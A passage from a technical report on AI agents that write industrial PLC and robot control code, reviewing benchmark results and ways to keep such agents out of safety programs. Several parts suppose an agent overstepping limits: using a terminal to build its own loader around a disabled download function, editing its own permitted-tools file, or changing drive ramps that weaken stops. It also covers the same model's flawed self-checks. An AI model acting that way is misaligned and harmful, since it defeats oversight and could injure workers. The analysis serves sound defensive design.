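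The generator had 16 tools for tasks such as loading programs, reading the event log and accessing input and output signals, but none for editing the safety configuration. This separation came from the choice of tools, because RobotStudio also contains the SafeMove editor. ABB's user rights would be the only barrier to an agent that could operate all of RobotStudio through its graphical interface. Zhou and colleagues did not validate the system with a safety PLC, so their results show little about how generated motion code behaves when doors open or light curtains trip.

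### The 2025 robot standard

The new edition of ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, covers the robot itself in Part 1 (ISO, 2025) and robot applications and cells in Part 2 (ISO, 2025). Part 1 now requires more than 20 safety functions, up from only a few in the 2011 version, according to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*. Part 2 adds sections on safety functions and cybersecurity and a binding annex on how well safety functions must perform, as a summary by IDEC shows.

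Under the standard, a robot needs more than a speed limit of 250 millimeters per second to count as harmless. ELE Times describes allowances for small robots that weigh less than 10 kilograms, move at less than 250 millimeters per second and exert less than 50 newtons. The palletizing robot in the cell would meet only the speed condition.

According to The Robot Report, the cybersecurity requirements in Part 1 apply as far as they affect robot safety. That surely includes access to the safety configuration, whether by an intruder or by a plant's own AI agent. Detailed guidance is still scarce, though the ELE Times article mentions further work in a separate document, ISO 20218-3. Plants should also check which edition of the standard their robot meets, since ABB's June 2025 manual still lists the 2011 version.

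### A safety PLC around the robot

A robot's safety controller measures the arm but normally has no view of the people around it. The safety PLC reads the door and the light curtain but does not measure the arm. In the example cell, they could divide the work like this, with safe signals between them:

| Event | Safety PLC | Robot's safety controller |
|---|---|---|
| Someone opens the guard door | Reads the switch and sends a stop | Checks that the robot brakes fast enough, and otherwise removes power at once |
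| Someone works beside the stationary robot | Turns on standstill supervision | Removes power if a supervised axis moves |
| The arm leaves its permitted zone | Receives the violation signal and stops the conveyor | Stops the robot |
| The robot changes its gripper | Signals which tool is attached | Applies the shape and speed points of that tool |

The motion program does not appear in the table because none of these reactions should depend on it.

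Stops that begin in the PLC take longer. SafeMove needs up to 10 milliseconds to respond to a stop over a safe network, plus the network cycle. If the PLC logic takes up to 30 milliseconds, as in the earlier GuardLogix example, and the network cycle is 8 milliseconds, the total is up to 48 milliseconds. At 1.5 meters per second, the arm travels about 7 centimeters in that time before it begins to brake. If a generator raises the programmed speed, the arm travels farther and uses up more of the distance between the robot and the light curtain, unless the robot's configuration limits the speed to the value the designer assumed.

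The two controllers may also have different ratings. SafeMove reaches only PL d, so if people enter the cell so often that the guard door needs PL e, the designer has to remove power from the motors another way.

Some robots let the safety PLC control their operating mode as well as stop them. The release notes on Devicebase describe an option to do this over a safe network on Universal Robots machines. This keeps mode selection out of the motion program, but anyone who can change the safety program can then also change the robot's mode.

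## How language models generate control code and how often it fails

Language models now write PLC programs that usually compile, but many of these programs do the wrong thing when run. Researchers have therefore built systems that check each draft with compilers, proofs and simulations and send the errors back to the model. These checks catch many small mistakes but work less well when the program is based on a wrong assumption about the machine, because the same model often writes the checks.

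### The generation loop

Suppose an engineer asks for code that holds back the next pallet until the robot has finished stacking. Most research systems do not answer at once but run a loop:

1. The system reads the requirement and the list of inputs and outputs, such as `Robot_Busy` and `Conveyor_Run`.
2. It searches manuals, function libraries and older programs, and adds useful passages to the request.
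3. The model plans the logic and writes a draft, usually in Structured Text.
4. A compiler translates the draft and reports errors.
5. A proof tool or a simulation checks what the code does.
6. The model revises the draft until it passes the checks or the budget runs out.

Retrieval, the search in step 2, matters because every PLC maker has its own function blocks and variant of Structured Text, and companies publish little of their code. Kersting, Rummel and Benndorf (2025), in *Vendor-Aware Industrial Agents*, gave several models 100 programming requests for Mitsubishi Electric controllers. When GPT-5 received passages from the manuals and a detailed prompt, the share of its programs that compiled rose from 56 to 87 percent. A small model the team trained for this task reached 86 percent with retrieval. It can run on an engineering laptop, so companies can use it without sending their code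 to a cloud service.

A compiler catches misspelled variables and mismatched data types. It would accept this line, which runs the belt exactly when it should stand still:

`Conveyor_Run := Robot_Busy;`

To catch this mistake, someone has to state a property that the program should have, for example that `Conveyor_Run` is never 1 while `Robot_Busy` is 1. A model checker, a kind of proof tool, translates the program into a mathematical model and looks for a sequence of inputs that breaks this property. If there is none, the property holds for every sequence, including those nobody thought to test.

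The difficulty is the number of sequences. For n true-or-false inputs over k scans, it is:

number of input sequences = 2^(n × k)

Ten on/off inputs over five scans give 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, possible input sequences. Model checkers use shortcuts to avoid trying every sequence, but they can still run out of time, and timers make checking harder. Simulation handles timers well but covers only the sequences that somebody has chosen.

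### Early proofs and their gaps

Fakih, Dharmaji and colleagues (2024) built LLM4PLC, an early version of this loop. A user guides the model with help from a grammar checker, a compiler and a model checker. LLM4PLC raised the share of successful generations from 47 to 72 percent, but the tasks came from a standard library that the models may have memorized. According to *Agents4PLC* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), LLM4PLC verified only the design, not the code, so the final program could differ from the verified design.

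Agents4PLC uses separate agents to retrieve examples and to plan, write, debug and verify the program. A language model turns the requirement into formal properties, and a model checker verifies the code against them. On 23 published tasks, every program compiled and 14 passed the formal check. A pass shows only that the program satisfies those properties, which may not fully capture the requirement. The check also doesn't cover how the machine responds to the program.

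Even properties that people prepare in advance can be wrong. In *SemaPLC*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reused a larger, 117-task version of the Agents4PLC benchmark. After PLC engineers audited it, the team revised 53 tasks, correcting wrong constants, contradictions and properties that any program would satisfy. Properties that a model writes on the spot deserve at least as much suspicion.

LLM4PLC also depended heavily on its user. When Yang, Wu and colleagues ran it without human guidance for *AutoPLC* (2024), fewer than 5 percent of its programs passed the formal check, compared with 43 percent for GPT-4o on its own. GPT-4o had trouble writing valid formal models, and the open-source compiler sometimes rejected correct code, which led the model to try to repair errors that did not exist.

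### Code that compiles and code that works

Yang and colleagues' system, AutoPLC, avoids the second problem by sending its drafts to the makers' engineering tools, CODESYS and Siemens' TIA Portal. It also retrieves similar programs and descriptions of the maker's functions. On a set of 914 tasks, more than 90 percent of its programs compiled. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model inside AutoPLC, was used on its own for tasks from a library of Siemens functions, only 15 percent of its programs compiled.

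AutoPLC was less impressive at producing code that behaved correctly. Yang and colleagues ran test suites for 71 tasks on which both AutoPLC and a general coding system, MapCoder, had produced code that compiled. AutoPLC passed every test on 35 of them and MapCoder on 34. AutoPLC's specialized knowledge evidently helped its code compile, but made almost no difference to whether compiled code worked. Nobody had written formal specifications for the 914 tasks, so there was no formal proof that the code was correct.

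Five experts also read samples of the generated code, and their median score for the safety of the programs that compiled was 5 out of 5. Reviewers can miss a lot when they only read code, though, and some of the experts' comments were more critical than their scores. One expert objected to an interlock between the forward and reverse directions of a motor because the program inferred the relay's state from the push button, although a relay takes time to respond to the button.

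In *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how often generated programs compiled and how often they behaved correctly on 301 tasks. They ran each generated program beside a reference program and compared the outputs after every scan. Across eight models and four methods, 84 percent of the programs compiled but only 72 percent behaved correctly. GPT-5.5, when answering directly, produced programs that compiled in 97 percent of tasks and behaved correctly in 84 percent. The models' direct answers were correct in 87 percent of tasks whose reference program had at most 20 lines, but in only 49 percent of those with more than 80.

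Many of the errors were brief. In one task, a register had to shift four bits by one place, so that 1111 became 0111. GPT-4o's program assigned the bits in the wrong order and produced 0000. Two scans later, a reset brought the outputs back into agreement with the reference. Checking only the last scan would have missed 98 of 157 such behavioral failures, and checking every fifth scan would have missed 34. A brief error can still have a lasting effect in the robot cell, where a reset signal that is wrong for a single scan may be enough to restore the robot's permission to move.

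### Generated logic in larger projects

*Spec2Control*, by Koziolek, Braun and colleagues (2025), describes a system for process plants such as refineries. The system turns customers' prose descriptions of their plants into function block diagrams. A language model chooses the blocks, connections and alarm limits, and ordinary software converts the result into a diagram. ABB, where the team works, is building the system into its commercial engineering tools.

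On 65 test cases, 98.6 percent of the connections that belong to the control strategy were correct, and the team estimates that the system could save 94 to 96 percent of the engineering time. How good this is depends on the size of the diagram. The example in *Spec2Control*, the controls for one chemical reactor, has 32 connections. If each had an independent 98.6 percent chance of being correct, the chance that all of them were correct would be:

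0.986³² ≈ 0.64

About one diagram in three of this size would then contain at least one wrong connection. Real errors probably cluster, which would leave more diagrams without any. The score measures whether the blocks are connected properly, not how the plant behaves. Before generating the diagram, the workflow makes one last check by calling a language model again to look for missing or malformed parts. It leaves the engineer to test the running logic.

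SemaPLC, which Tu and colleagues developed at the appliance maker Midea and the robot maker KUKA, does run the code. It reads a project's existing variables and blocks, compiles the new logic together with them, and runs a test copy while forcing inputs to chosen values. Any edit cancels all earlier results, so the system can report a pass only for the current version. A safety signature similarly ties an acceptance test to one exact program.

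One task shows the benefit of running the code. A controller had to use a setpoint of 500 when the flow was low and 2,500 when the flow sensor failed. SemaPLC's first version of the code compiled but used 2,500 in both cases. SemaPLC found the error by simulating a low flow and corrected it.

The results still leave much unchecked. SemaPLC passed 72.6 percent of the 117 single-block tasks on average, but a program passes if it satisfies 80 percent of its properties, so it may violate one in five. On 65 tasks within larger projects, SemaPLC scored an average of 52.2 out of 100 for matching the reference outputs, compared with 31.4 for the best competing system. With GPT-5.5, its lead shrank to 65.4 against 63.6. The score excludes alarm and fault outputs. In a separate analysis of programs that contained timers, the model checker could neither prove nor disprove any of the 174 properties.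 Muting a light curtain depends on a timer, so this is a serious gap for verifying safety logic in the same way.

In KUKA's internal projects, the system reportedly cut PLC development time by 45 percent on average. Engineers evidently find such code useful even when they have to correct it.

### Programs in a simulated plant

Comparing outputs with a reference does not show what a program does to a machine. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *PLCWorld*, therefore connected generated programs to a simulated plant. Every scan has three steps:

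`outputs, memory = program(inputs, memory)`

`plant = simulation(plant, outputs)`

`inputs = sensors(plant)`

The program receives new sensor values only when its own commands have changed the plant. Suppose it closes a gripper, waits for a fixed time and raises the lift. If the gripper takes slightly longer than that but stays within its specified range, the lift goes up without the workpiece. The commands come in the right order, but the program never checks that the gripper is holding anything, which is the same kind of mistake as the one with the motor relay.

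The benchmark has 100 tasks. Half involve moving equipment and half involve handling material. An easy task involves one basic function, such as picking up a product. A medium task combines several functions of one job. In a hard task, independent jobs compete for equipment, as when two orders need the same shuttle. Each program runs under several conditions with different starting positions, response times or requests, which gives 473 cases.

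Kim and colleagues score success and safety separately. A case succeeds if the plant reaches the required state in time and in the right way. A program commits a safety violation if it breaks a stated constraint at any point, for example by giving conflicting commands, ignoring an interlock or making a prohibited movement. The scoring seems sound, since reference programs succeeded in all 473 cases without a violation, and each of 542 deliberately faulty programs triggered the rule it was supposed to break. Four practitioners reviewed the tasks, and the team revised 18 of them as a result.

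Six models each wrote three programs for every task. GPT-5.5 had the highest overall success rate, 62.65 percent, slightly ahead of Gemini 3.8 Flash. Its results varied widely by group:

| Task group | Cases that succeeded | Violations, among cases that ran |
|---|---|---|
| Moving equipment, easy | 73.33% | 1.67% |
| Moving equipment, medium | 75.58% | 7.05% |
| Moving equipment, hard | 15.97% | 65.12% |
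| Handling material, easy | 97.83% | 0.00% |
| Handling material, medium | 93.06% | 1.77% |
| Handling material, hard | 27.87% | 32.24% |

Across both kinds of task, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 83.96 percent of easy cases, 84.09 percent of medium cases and 24.51 percent of hard cases. The hard tasks are also much larger, which probably contributes to the drop alongside any effect of coordination. Hard tasks about moving equipment have 128 input and output signals on average, compared with 9 for easy ones. When Kim and colleagues doubled the time limit for completing the task, GPT-5.5's overall success rate rose by only 1.34 percentage points, so slow programs were not the main problem.

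Of GPT-5.5's 1,419 cases, 1,393 ran in the plant:

| | No violation | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| Task succeeded | 873 | 16 |
| Task failed | 289 | 215 |

Most violations occurred in cases where the task also failed, and somebody would notice the failure. The 16 cases that completed the task but violated a constraint are more troubling, because an engineer who checks only whether the product arrives would accept them. Other models had such cases more often. Gemini 3.1 Pro violated a constraint in 71 of its 758 successful cases, or about one in eleven.

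Before each program ran, a check tested whether it had the required structure and used the inputs and outputs correctly. Of the cases whose programs passed, 37.33 percent still failed the task, violated a constraint, or both. The check included neither full compilation nor proof, so the figure does not measure how many faults would survive thorough verification. Compilation alone does not seem to help much, though. AutoPLC's programs that compiled in CODESYS failed or violated a constraint in 179 of 452 cases (40 percent).

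In the robot cell, a standard program with such faults might make the gripper hit a pallet or drop a box. The safety PLC and the robot's safety controller might not prevent the damage.

### Four workflows without a consistent gain

Kim and colleagues also adapted LLM4PLC, Agents4PLC, AutoPLC and SemaPLC to the benchmark, ran all four with GPT-5.5, and compared them with one set of direct answers from the same model.

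| Method | Cases that succeeded | Violations, among cases that ran | Median tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 61.10% | 19.2% | 11,500 |
| LLM4PLC | 57.93% | 19.4% | 48,300 |
| Agents4PLC | 52.85% | 18.0% | 73,100 |
| AutoPLC | 63.00% | 15.6% | 31,000 |
| SemaPLC | 55.39% | 19.1% | 523,900 |

Tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, largely determine the cost. The team measured token use on a separate sample of 18 tasks. SemaPLC used about 45 times as many tokens as a direct answer and succeeded less often. The team ran each workflow only once per task, and no workflow's success rate was statistically clearly different from that of direct answers. AutoPLC had somewhat fewer violations overall, but not in every group.

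The formal checks rarely reached a verdict, so these results do not show that verification is useless. Agents4PLC reached its 120-second proof limit on 69 of the 100 tasks, and LLM4PLC obtained formal approval for its plan on just one. On the 18 sample tasks, LLM4PLC revised its first program only five times and AutoPLC twice. More likely, compilers and short proofs cannot supply knowledge about the machine, such as how long a gripper takes to close.

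When Agents4PLC reached a verdict, it was not very informative. It proved the properties for 11 tasks, and those programs succeeded in 37 of 40 cases. On another 14 tasks, the model checker found violated properties and the workflow ran out of plans to try, yet those programs succeeded in 49 of 53 cases. Both success rates are about 92 percent, and neither group had any violations in these cases. The tasks differ, so the rates are not directly comparable, but some of the properties probably did not match what the machine needed.

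### A sensor that the program and its proof misread

All three failures among the proved programs come from one easy task. A gripper holding a workpiece has to release it onto a receiver when the receiver is ready. The input `X22` switches on when the receiver has received the workpiece. Agents4PLC's program used `X22` as the signal that the receiver was ready, so it would open the gripper only when `X22` was on.

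The gripper opens only after the workpiece arrives, but the workpiece cannot arrive until the gripper opens. In the simulation, the gripper stayed closed for all 1,600 scans under each of the three conditions. The task stalled without violating any safety constraint.

This program had passed model checking. GPT-5.5 had written the properties from the task description without seeing the code, and it had made the same mistake. One property, which the program satisfied, allowed the gripper to open only if `X22` was on, and the accompanying explanation described the signal as showing that the receiver was ready.

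The proof also let every input take any value at any time. It therefore included cases where `X22` was on while the gripper still held the workpiece. The program worked in those cases, but they cannot happen in the plant. Only a model of the machine in which `X22` depends on the gripper could show that the program would wait forever.

### Checks by the same author

Hiding the code from the property writer prevents it from copying the code's mistakes, but not from making them again. If p is the chance that the code misreads the specification, and s is the chance that the check then contains the same misreading, the chance that an error gets through in this way is:

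P(unnoticed) = p × s

Suppose the code misreads a signal in 5 percent of tasks. If a reviewer repeats the mistake one time in 20, it goes unnoticed in 0.25 percent of tasks. If the model that wrote the code checks it instead and repeats the mistake four times out of five, it goes unnoticed in 4 percent of tasks, so the second check achieves very little. These numbers are illustrative, since Kim and colleagues describe one case and did not measure how often such misreadings occur.

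Checks that a model writes for itself do catch other errors. Chen and colleagues had each model write tests first, as a separate task, then produce five programs and select the one that did best. Together with compiler repairs, this raised the share of correct programs from 74.63 to 83.31 percent. The gain was only about 2 percentage points with GPT-5.5, perhaps because a stronger model makes fewer careless errors, so more of its remaining errors are misunderstandings. Chen and colleagues, like Tu and colleagues, warn that code and tests written by the same model can share a misunderstanding.

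The stalled gripper was harmless, but a misreading can also go the other way. Suppose a guard door's switch sends 1 when the door is closed, and a model takes 1 to mean open. It writes:

`Enable = NOT Door_Switch`

It also writes the property that `Enable` is never 1 while `Door_Switch` is 1. The proof succeeds, but the robot can move only when the door is open. Anyone who opened the door during an acceptance test would discover the error immediately. A misreading that matters only during an invalid muting sequence would be much harder to find.

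The machinery standard's requirement for a second reviewer addresses the same problem. A second agent running on the same model is a poor substitute for that reviewer. An engineer who knows the machine should write the most important properties, or at least confirm in plain language what each signal means. A simulation from the machine builder is also valuable if the generator did not write it.

### What remains untested

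PLCWorld probably understates what current agents can do. In the direct tests, each model had to answer in a single turn, without tools and without seeing its program run. An agent that could watch the gripper stall would have a good chance of correcting the error. The models tested are also older than the best available in December 2026. However, programs may fail more often on real machines than in the simulated plant. The simulation does not model contact forces or deformation, and Kim and colleagues have not compared its responses with measurements from physical equipment.

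The safety constraints in the benchmark are rules for the ordinary control program, such as not moving a carriage while a tool is in the way, rather than certified safety functions. The tasks do not involve a safety PLC, a required performance level or an acceptance test. GPT-5.5's violation rate of 65.12 percent in hard cases is therefore not an estimate of how often it would get guard door functions wrong.

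A brief search of arXiv, where most of this research appears, found no tests of code generators on certified safety programs or safety function blocks. The existing results are hard to transfer to safety programs. PLCWorld and most of the other studies use Structured Text, which Siemens and Rockwell do not support in safety programs. Spec2Control produces function block diagrams, but for process control.

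A model might do better on a safety program than on a hard PLCWorld task, because safety programs are often short and certified blocks contain much of the difficult logic. It could still connect the blocks wrongly or set the wrong times. A useful test would be to have a model write a program from a written safety specification and a set of certified blocks, then open every door in every operating mode, break the light curtain in the wrong order, and compare the machine's response with expectations written by someone else.

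## Whether a generator can be confined to standard logic

Generated control code fails often enough that most plants will want to keep a generator out of the safety program. They might then expect its mistakes to stop production or damage goods, but not to injure anyone seriously. This expectation rests on four premises:

1. The generator cannot write safety code.
2. Its standard code cannot weaken a safety function.
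3. The plant notices any change to the safety program before the changed program runs.
4. The safety functions cover every serious hazard.

Change detection is a backup in case the generator changes the safety program despite access restrictions. Neither measure helps if a wrong signal from the standard program injures someone or if a hazard has no safety function. Manufacturers can sell tools for both measures, but whether standard code can cause injury and whether every hazard has a safety function depend on the individual machine.

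### Language as a barrier

Engineers write safety blocks for Siemens controllers in ladder logic or function block diagram, so a generator limited to Structured Text could not produce any. But the Eigen Engineering Agent, Siemens' AI agent for TIA Portal, writes both ladder logic and Structured Text, according to Siemens' *10 ways Industrial AI is changing how engineers work*. Antomatix's blog review, *Siemens Eigen Engineering Agent*, reports that newer releases add support for function block diagrams.

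Language models work best with text, and graphical code is becoming easier to exchange as text. On Siemens' support forum, Pegaia (2024) introduced SIMATIC SD, a readable text format in which TIA Portal can export and import ladder blocks from version 20. Pegaia considers it ideal for code generation by external tools. According to Antomatix, version 21 extends the format to function block diagrams and "safety variants". Beckhoff's safety editor can import and export XML files (Beckhoff, *Import and export of XML files*, 2024).

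At least one user, mau_reis (2025), has exported safety blocks written in ladder from TIA Portal through Openness, Siemens' programming interface. The user then asked how to import them. The replies pointed to documentation and sample code, but nobody reported importing a safety block successfully. A generator could therefore read safety logic as text, but the thread doesn't show that it could write the logic back.

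SIMATIC AX, a newer Siemens tool for writing control code as text, has a stricter limit. According to an answer in the forum thread *TIAX library development workflow and safety*, engineers can use AX code on a controller with active safety functions, but only in the standard program. They still have to write the safety program in TIA Portal. A generator that works only in AX therefore cannot write safety code. However, the person answering, apparently a member of the product team, announced a first release with fail-safe programming for the end of 2026, so a plant should not rely on this limit to confine a generator to standard logic.

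### Interfaces, accounts and controllers

Other software usually edits a TIA Portal project through Openness. Siemens' *Readme TIA Portal Openness* (2025) mentions restrictions for fail-safe projects but refers readers to the safety manual for details. It also advises engineers to run Openness programs with ordinary Windows user rights, which do not determine who may edit the safety program.

Siemens has gradually made more of its safety software accessible through Openness. The release notes for version 16, in Devicebase's *Siemens has a new version of the Step 7 safety V16*, list "Openness with set F-password", which suggests that other programs can work on a project that has a safety password. Since version 21, they can also set the parameters of many fail-safe input and output modules at once, according to Devicebase's *Extension of Flexible F-Link from 100 to 1500 bytes*. One of these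 parameters sets whether a module compares both channels of a door switch or reads only one. A careless bulk edit could therefore weaken the protection at every guard door on a production line, although it would also change the safety signature.

User accounts are a better barrier because they do not depend on which languages or functions the tool supports. Devicebase's *Support for the new virtual PLC with Failsafe 1507VF* reports that Siemens' central user management takes permissions for fail-safe functions into account from version 20. Beckhoff's TwinSAFE has its own users, passwords and user rights. A plant can give an agent an account that is allowed to edit the conveyor code but not the safety program. This does not work if the agent uses a window where an engineer has already logged in to the safety program.

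Putting the safety program in a separate controller with its own project removes most of these concerns. The generator's project then contains no safety program that a wrong permission or an open session could expose. The generator must also be unable to load anything into the safety controller over the network.

### What the makers' agents can do

Three large makers have introduced agents that write control code. Their public descriptions cover different amounts of detail:

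| Agent | Code | Hardware settings | Drives | Safety blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens Eigen | Writes and adapts standard PLC languages, including ladder | Adds and configures devices and networks | Reads and writes parameters | Not mentioned |
| Beckhoff TwinCAT CoAgent | Suggests PLC code | Helps configure inputs and outputs | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Rockwell FactoryTalk Conductor | Generates PLC code | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

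Eigen can do the most. It reads a project's blocks, data types and drive configuration, and has been available for TIA Portal versions 19 to 21 since May 2026 (Siemens Xcelerator Community, *Meet Eigen Engineering Agent*, 2026). It can change the properties of many PLC objects at once (Siemens, *Eigen Engineering Agent*) and set up drives from a spreadsheet. It can also read electrical drawings, add the devices they show and create the matching PLC variables. Siemens does not say whether these functions skip safety blocks and fail-safe modules, or what Eigen can do while an engineer is logged in to the safety program.

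Siemens also advertises that Eigen validates its own work, but this does not replace an independent check. Antomatix notes that Siemens does not guarantee correct code and tells engineers to check the results.

CoAgent relies more visibly on the engineer. According to Beckhoff's *TwinCAT CoAgent Accelerates Automation Programming with Built-In AI Tools* (2026), engineers review and approve every result before CoAgent applies it. CoAgent uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect a language model to tools, and has separate connections for PLC code, inputs and outputs, and operator screens. TwinSAFE modules sit among the ordinary input and output terminals, so a plant needs to know whether CoAgent's input and output functions can change them. Beckhoff's announcement does not discuss TwinSAFE. Customers can also connect their own MCP servers, so a plant could give CoAgent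 access to safety files even if Beckhoff did not.

The approval step should catch an obvious intrusion, such as a new muting time. It is less likely to catch a plausible change to a standard variable that the safety program reads. An engineer who approves dozens of suggestions a day may also start to approve them without much thought.

FactoryTalk Conductor is not on sale yet. EconoTimes' *Rockwell and NVIDIA Demonstrate Offline AI Agent for Local PLC Code* (2026) reports that Rockwell showed it at an NVIDIA conference that ended on 3 December 2026, together with OpenShell, NVIDIA's software for restricting agents. OpenShell initially denies the agent all access, then permits only approved files, systems and network destinations, and it can log blocked attempts. The companies gave no results on safety validation, according to EconoTimes, which expects a commercial release in the first quarter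 of 2027.

OpenShell's approach is promising, but its file rules may be too coarse. In a GuardLogix project, the standard and safety programs share one file, so an agent allowed to write to that file could change both. The plant would need to keep the safety program in a separate project, or give the agent only exported standard routines and have other software import them.

The missing information about safety blocks does not show that any of these agents can edit them, but a plant can test this on a copy of its project. An engineer logs out of the safety program, asks the agent to raise the muting time from 8 to 20 seconds, and checks whether the signature has changed. The engineer then repeats the request while logged in, and also asks the agent to change a module setting and a drive parameter. The plant should repeat these tests after updates. Siemens adds new capabilities to the existing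 Eigen subscription, so the agent may be able to do more next year even if the plant orders nothing new.

### TiaCommander

Independent developers also offer agent tools for TIA Portal. SIA A4 Studio's *TiaCommander* connects assistants such as Claude Code and Codex CLI to TIA Portal through Openness. Version 3.42 has 230 actions, which let an agent create blocks in ladder, function block diagram or Structured Text, compile the project, change network settings and load the result into the controller.

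TiaCommander can store controller passwords in encrypted form. When the agent connects to read live values, the tool enters a stored password automatically without showing it to the agent. The documentation describes this for live data, not for loading programs. But hiding a password from an agent does little to restrict it if a tool enters the password on request.

Before loading a program, TiaCommander compiles it and requires the agent to include the text "I understand this will modify the PLC" as a parameter of its command. This may make an accidental download less likely, but it does not prove that a person approved the download. By default, the tool also starts the controller afterward.

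The documentation does not mention safety programs, and all six controllers listed as tested are standard models. Siemens' password protection may well stop TiaCommander from changing a safety block. A plant would have to test this before giving the tool access to a fail-safe controller.

The developers strongly recommend adding a second tool that gives the agent a terminal, file management and code editing across the whole computer. This could let the agent get around limits on its actions. For example, if a plant disables TiaCommander's download function but gives the agent a terminal, the agent might write its own program that uses Openness to load the controller.

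### Instructions and enforced barriers

The simplest way to confine a generator is to tell it to leave the safety program alone. Antomatix used this kind of instruction in a test project for Eigen that contained a deliberate fault, `Start AND Stop` instead of `Start AND NOT Stop`. It asked the agent to find the cause but not to change anything yet. This is sensible for a test project, but the instruction does not remove the agent's ability to make changes.

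An instruction can fail even if the agent tries to follow it. The agent has to recognize which blocks belong to the safety program, and it may mistake a block called `Pallet_Opening` for conveyor code. It may also find that it can only finish its task by changing a setting that the instruction doesn't list.

An enforced barrier does not depend on the agent's understanding, because the engineering tool refuses any edit that the account lacks the right to make. The tool can also log the refusal, so staff can see that the agent tried. If the agent never attempts a forbidden edit, both methods can have the same effect for months, so a record with no forbidden edits does not show which one a plant has.

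The agent must also be unable to change or bypass the barrier. If an agent can edit the file that lists its permitted tools, the list is only an instruction that the agent may or may not follow. A password stored in a text file on the agent's computer has the same weakness.

### Standard code and drive settings

Even if a plant keeps the generator out of the safety program, a single line of standard code can still mute a light curtain unless the interface restricts standard signals to withdrawing permission.

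Drive settings need the same attention. Some safety functions stop a motor in two stages. The drive first brakes the motor along a ramp, and after a fixed delay the safety function removes torque. The delay is a safety setting, but the ramp can be an ordinary parameter of the kind Eigen can write.

Take a shuttle that carries pallets at 1 meter per second, with a delay of 0.6 seconds:

| Braking time from full speed | Distance after 0.6 seconds | Speed when torque goes off |
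|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 0.25 meters | 0 |
| 2 seconds | 0.51 meters | 0.7 meters per second |

With the longer ramp, the shuttle has traveled twice as far when the safety function removes torque, and it then coasts. A person who could safely reach the shuttle's path under the old setting might now get there before the shuttle stops. An engineer could have asked the agent for gentler braking because boxes were falling over. The safety program and its settings would be unchanged.

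Some drives monitor the braking and remove torque early if the motor doesn't slow down enough. That detects the problem but does not brake a shuttle that coasts once the torque is removed. The designer needs a mechanical brake, a greater distance, or a rule that nobody changes the ramp without measuring the stopping distance again.

Cross-reference functions could help an agent avoid such mistakes in code. TiaCommander can list which blocks read a PLC variable and which write it. An agent could check this list before each edit and ask for help if a safety block appears. The documentation does not state whether the list includes safety blocks, so an engineer should first test it on a variable that the safety program is known to read. The list would not show that a stopping distance depends on a drive's ramp.

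### Noticing a change before it runs

If a technician compares signatures once a month, a changed safety program could run unnoticed for weeks. To catch a change before it runs, the plant has to compare the signature before anyone loads the program. Openness version 21 lets a script read what Devicebase calls the offline signature, so the script can make this comparison without a connection to the controller.

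An automatic check could work like this:

1. The person responsible for safety stores the accepted signature where the agent cannot write.
2. The generator edits a copy of the project.
3. A separate computer compiles the copy and reads its safety signature.
4. If the signature differs from the stored one, the computer rejects the build and notifies an engineer.
5. If the signature matches, the computer loads the program and checks the signature in the controller.

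The script must also reject a build that has no signature. Openness can switch off a controller's fail-safe capability, and a poorly written script might then find no signature, skip the comparison and load a program without any safety functions.

The plant must also block other ways of loading programs onto the controller. If the agent can call TiaCommander's download function, it can bypass the separate computer. The plant should give the controller password only to that computer's account and to engineers who need it for maintenance.

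This check should detect almost every accidental edit to the safety program or its hardware settings. It cannot detect that a standard signal's meaning has changed or that a braking ramp is longer, because neither change affects the signature.

### Hazards without a safety function

Some hazards have no safety function. In the robot cell, for example, standard code can still open the gripper too early and drop a box on someone. In the PLCWorld tests, generated programs also violated machine constraints that no safety function would have enforced.

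Designers may have left a hazard without a safety function because they trusted the standard program. For example, a designer may have accepted a low fence next to a stack of boxes because the old program had stacked them reliably for ten years. That decision needs to be reviewed when a generator rewrites the stacking code. The information needed for the review is in the risk assessment, which the generator may never have been given.

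Generated code can also make a safety function act more often. Suppose ordinary control code normally keeps a tank from overfilling, and a safety function closes the inlet valve if it fails to do so. Each time the safety function has to act is called a demand. For functions that rarely have to act:

expected failures per year = demands per year × probability of failure per demand

Assume that the safety function fails once in 1,000 demands:

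| Demands per year | Expected failures per year | Average time between failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 1,000 years |
| 12 | 0.012 | 83 years |

If faulty generated code lets the tank fill too far once a month instead of once a year, the expected number of overflows rises twelvefold, even though the safety function is unchanged and its certificate is still correct. To bring overflows back to 0.001 a year, the safety function's failure probability would have to fall to about 0.00008 per demand, which is better than SIL 3 requires.

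This formula does not apply to every safety function. IEC 61508 treats a function as low-demand only if it has to act no more than once a year, so a function with 12 demands a year is high-demand, and designers use its rate of dangerous failures per hour instead. For a guard door opened every ten minutes around the clock, the formula and a failure probability of 0.001 would give more than 50 failures a year, which is absurd for a function rated PL d.

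The formula can also overestimate the overflow rate at 12 demands a year if the failures come from hidden hardware faults. Suppose a fault stays hidden until a yearly test. It lasts half a year on average, so a failure probability of 0.001 corresponds to 0.002 faults a year. If the first overflow reveals the fault and someone repairs it, this cause can produce at most 0.002 overflows a year, however many demands there are. The formula's figure of 0.012 is reasonable if every demand has its own chance of failure, for instance because one demand in 1,000 occurs under conditions the programmer forgot.

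More frequent demands on safety functions also matter on machines, although the calculation is different. Door switches and contactors wear out with use, so they will need replacing sooner if generated code doubles the number of stops. People also enter the cell more often when there are more jams, and the required performance level depends partly on how often they enter.

A plant can watch for this by counting the demands on each safety function before and after a change to the standard program. If the light curtain used to stop the robot twice a week and now does so twice a shift, someone should review the new code, even though the curtain has worked every time.

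### The usage levels of ISO/IEC TR 5469

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024 on functional safety and AI, sorts uses of AI by how they relate to a safety function:

| Level | Use of AI |
|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, and can make automatic decisions about its function |
| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, but cannot make such decisions, for example in diagnostics |
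| B1 | Used only to develop the safety-related system, and can make automatic decisions about the function under development |
| B2 | Used only to develop the safety-related system, without such decisions |
| C | Not part of the safety function, but can affect it indirectly |
| D | Not part of the safety function, and cannot affect it because of sufficient separation and control of behavior |

A generator that edits the safety program belongs at level B. It is at B1 if its edits take effect automatically, and closer to B2 if an engineer decides whether to accept each one.

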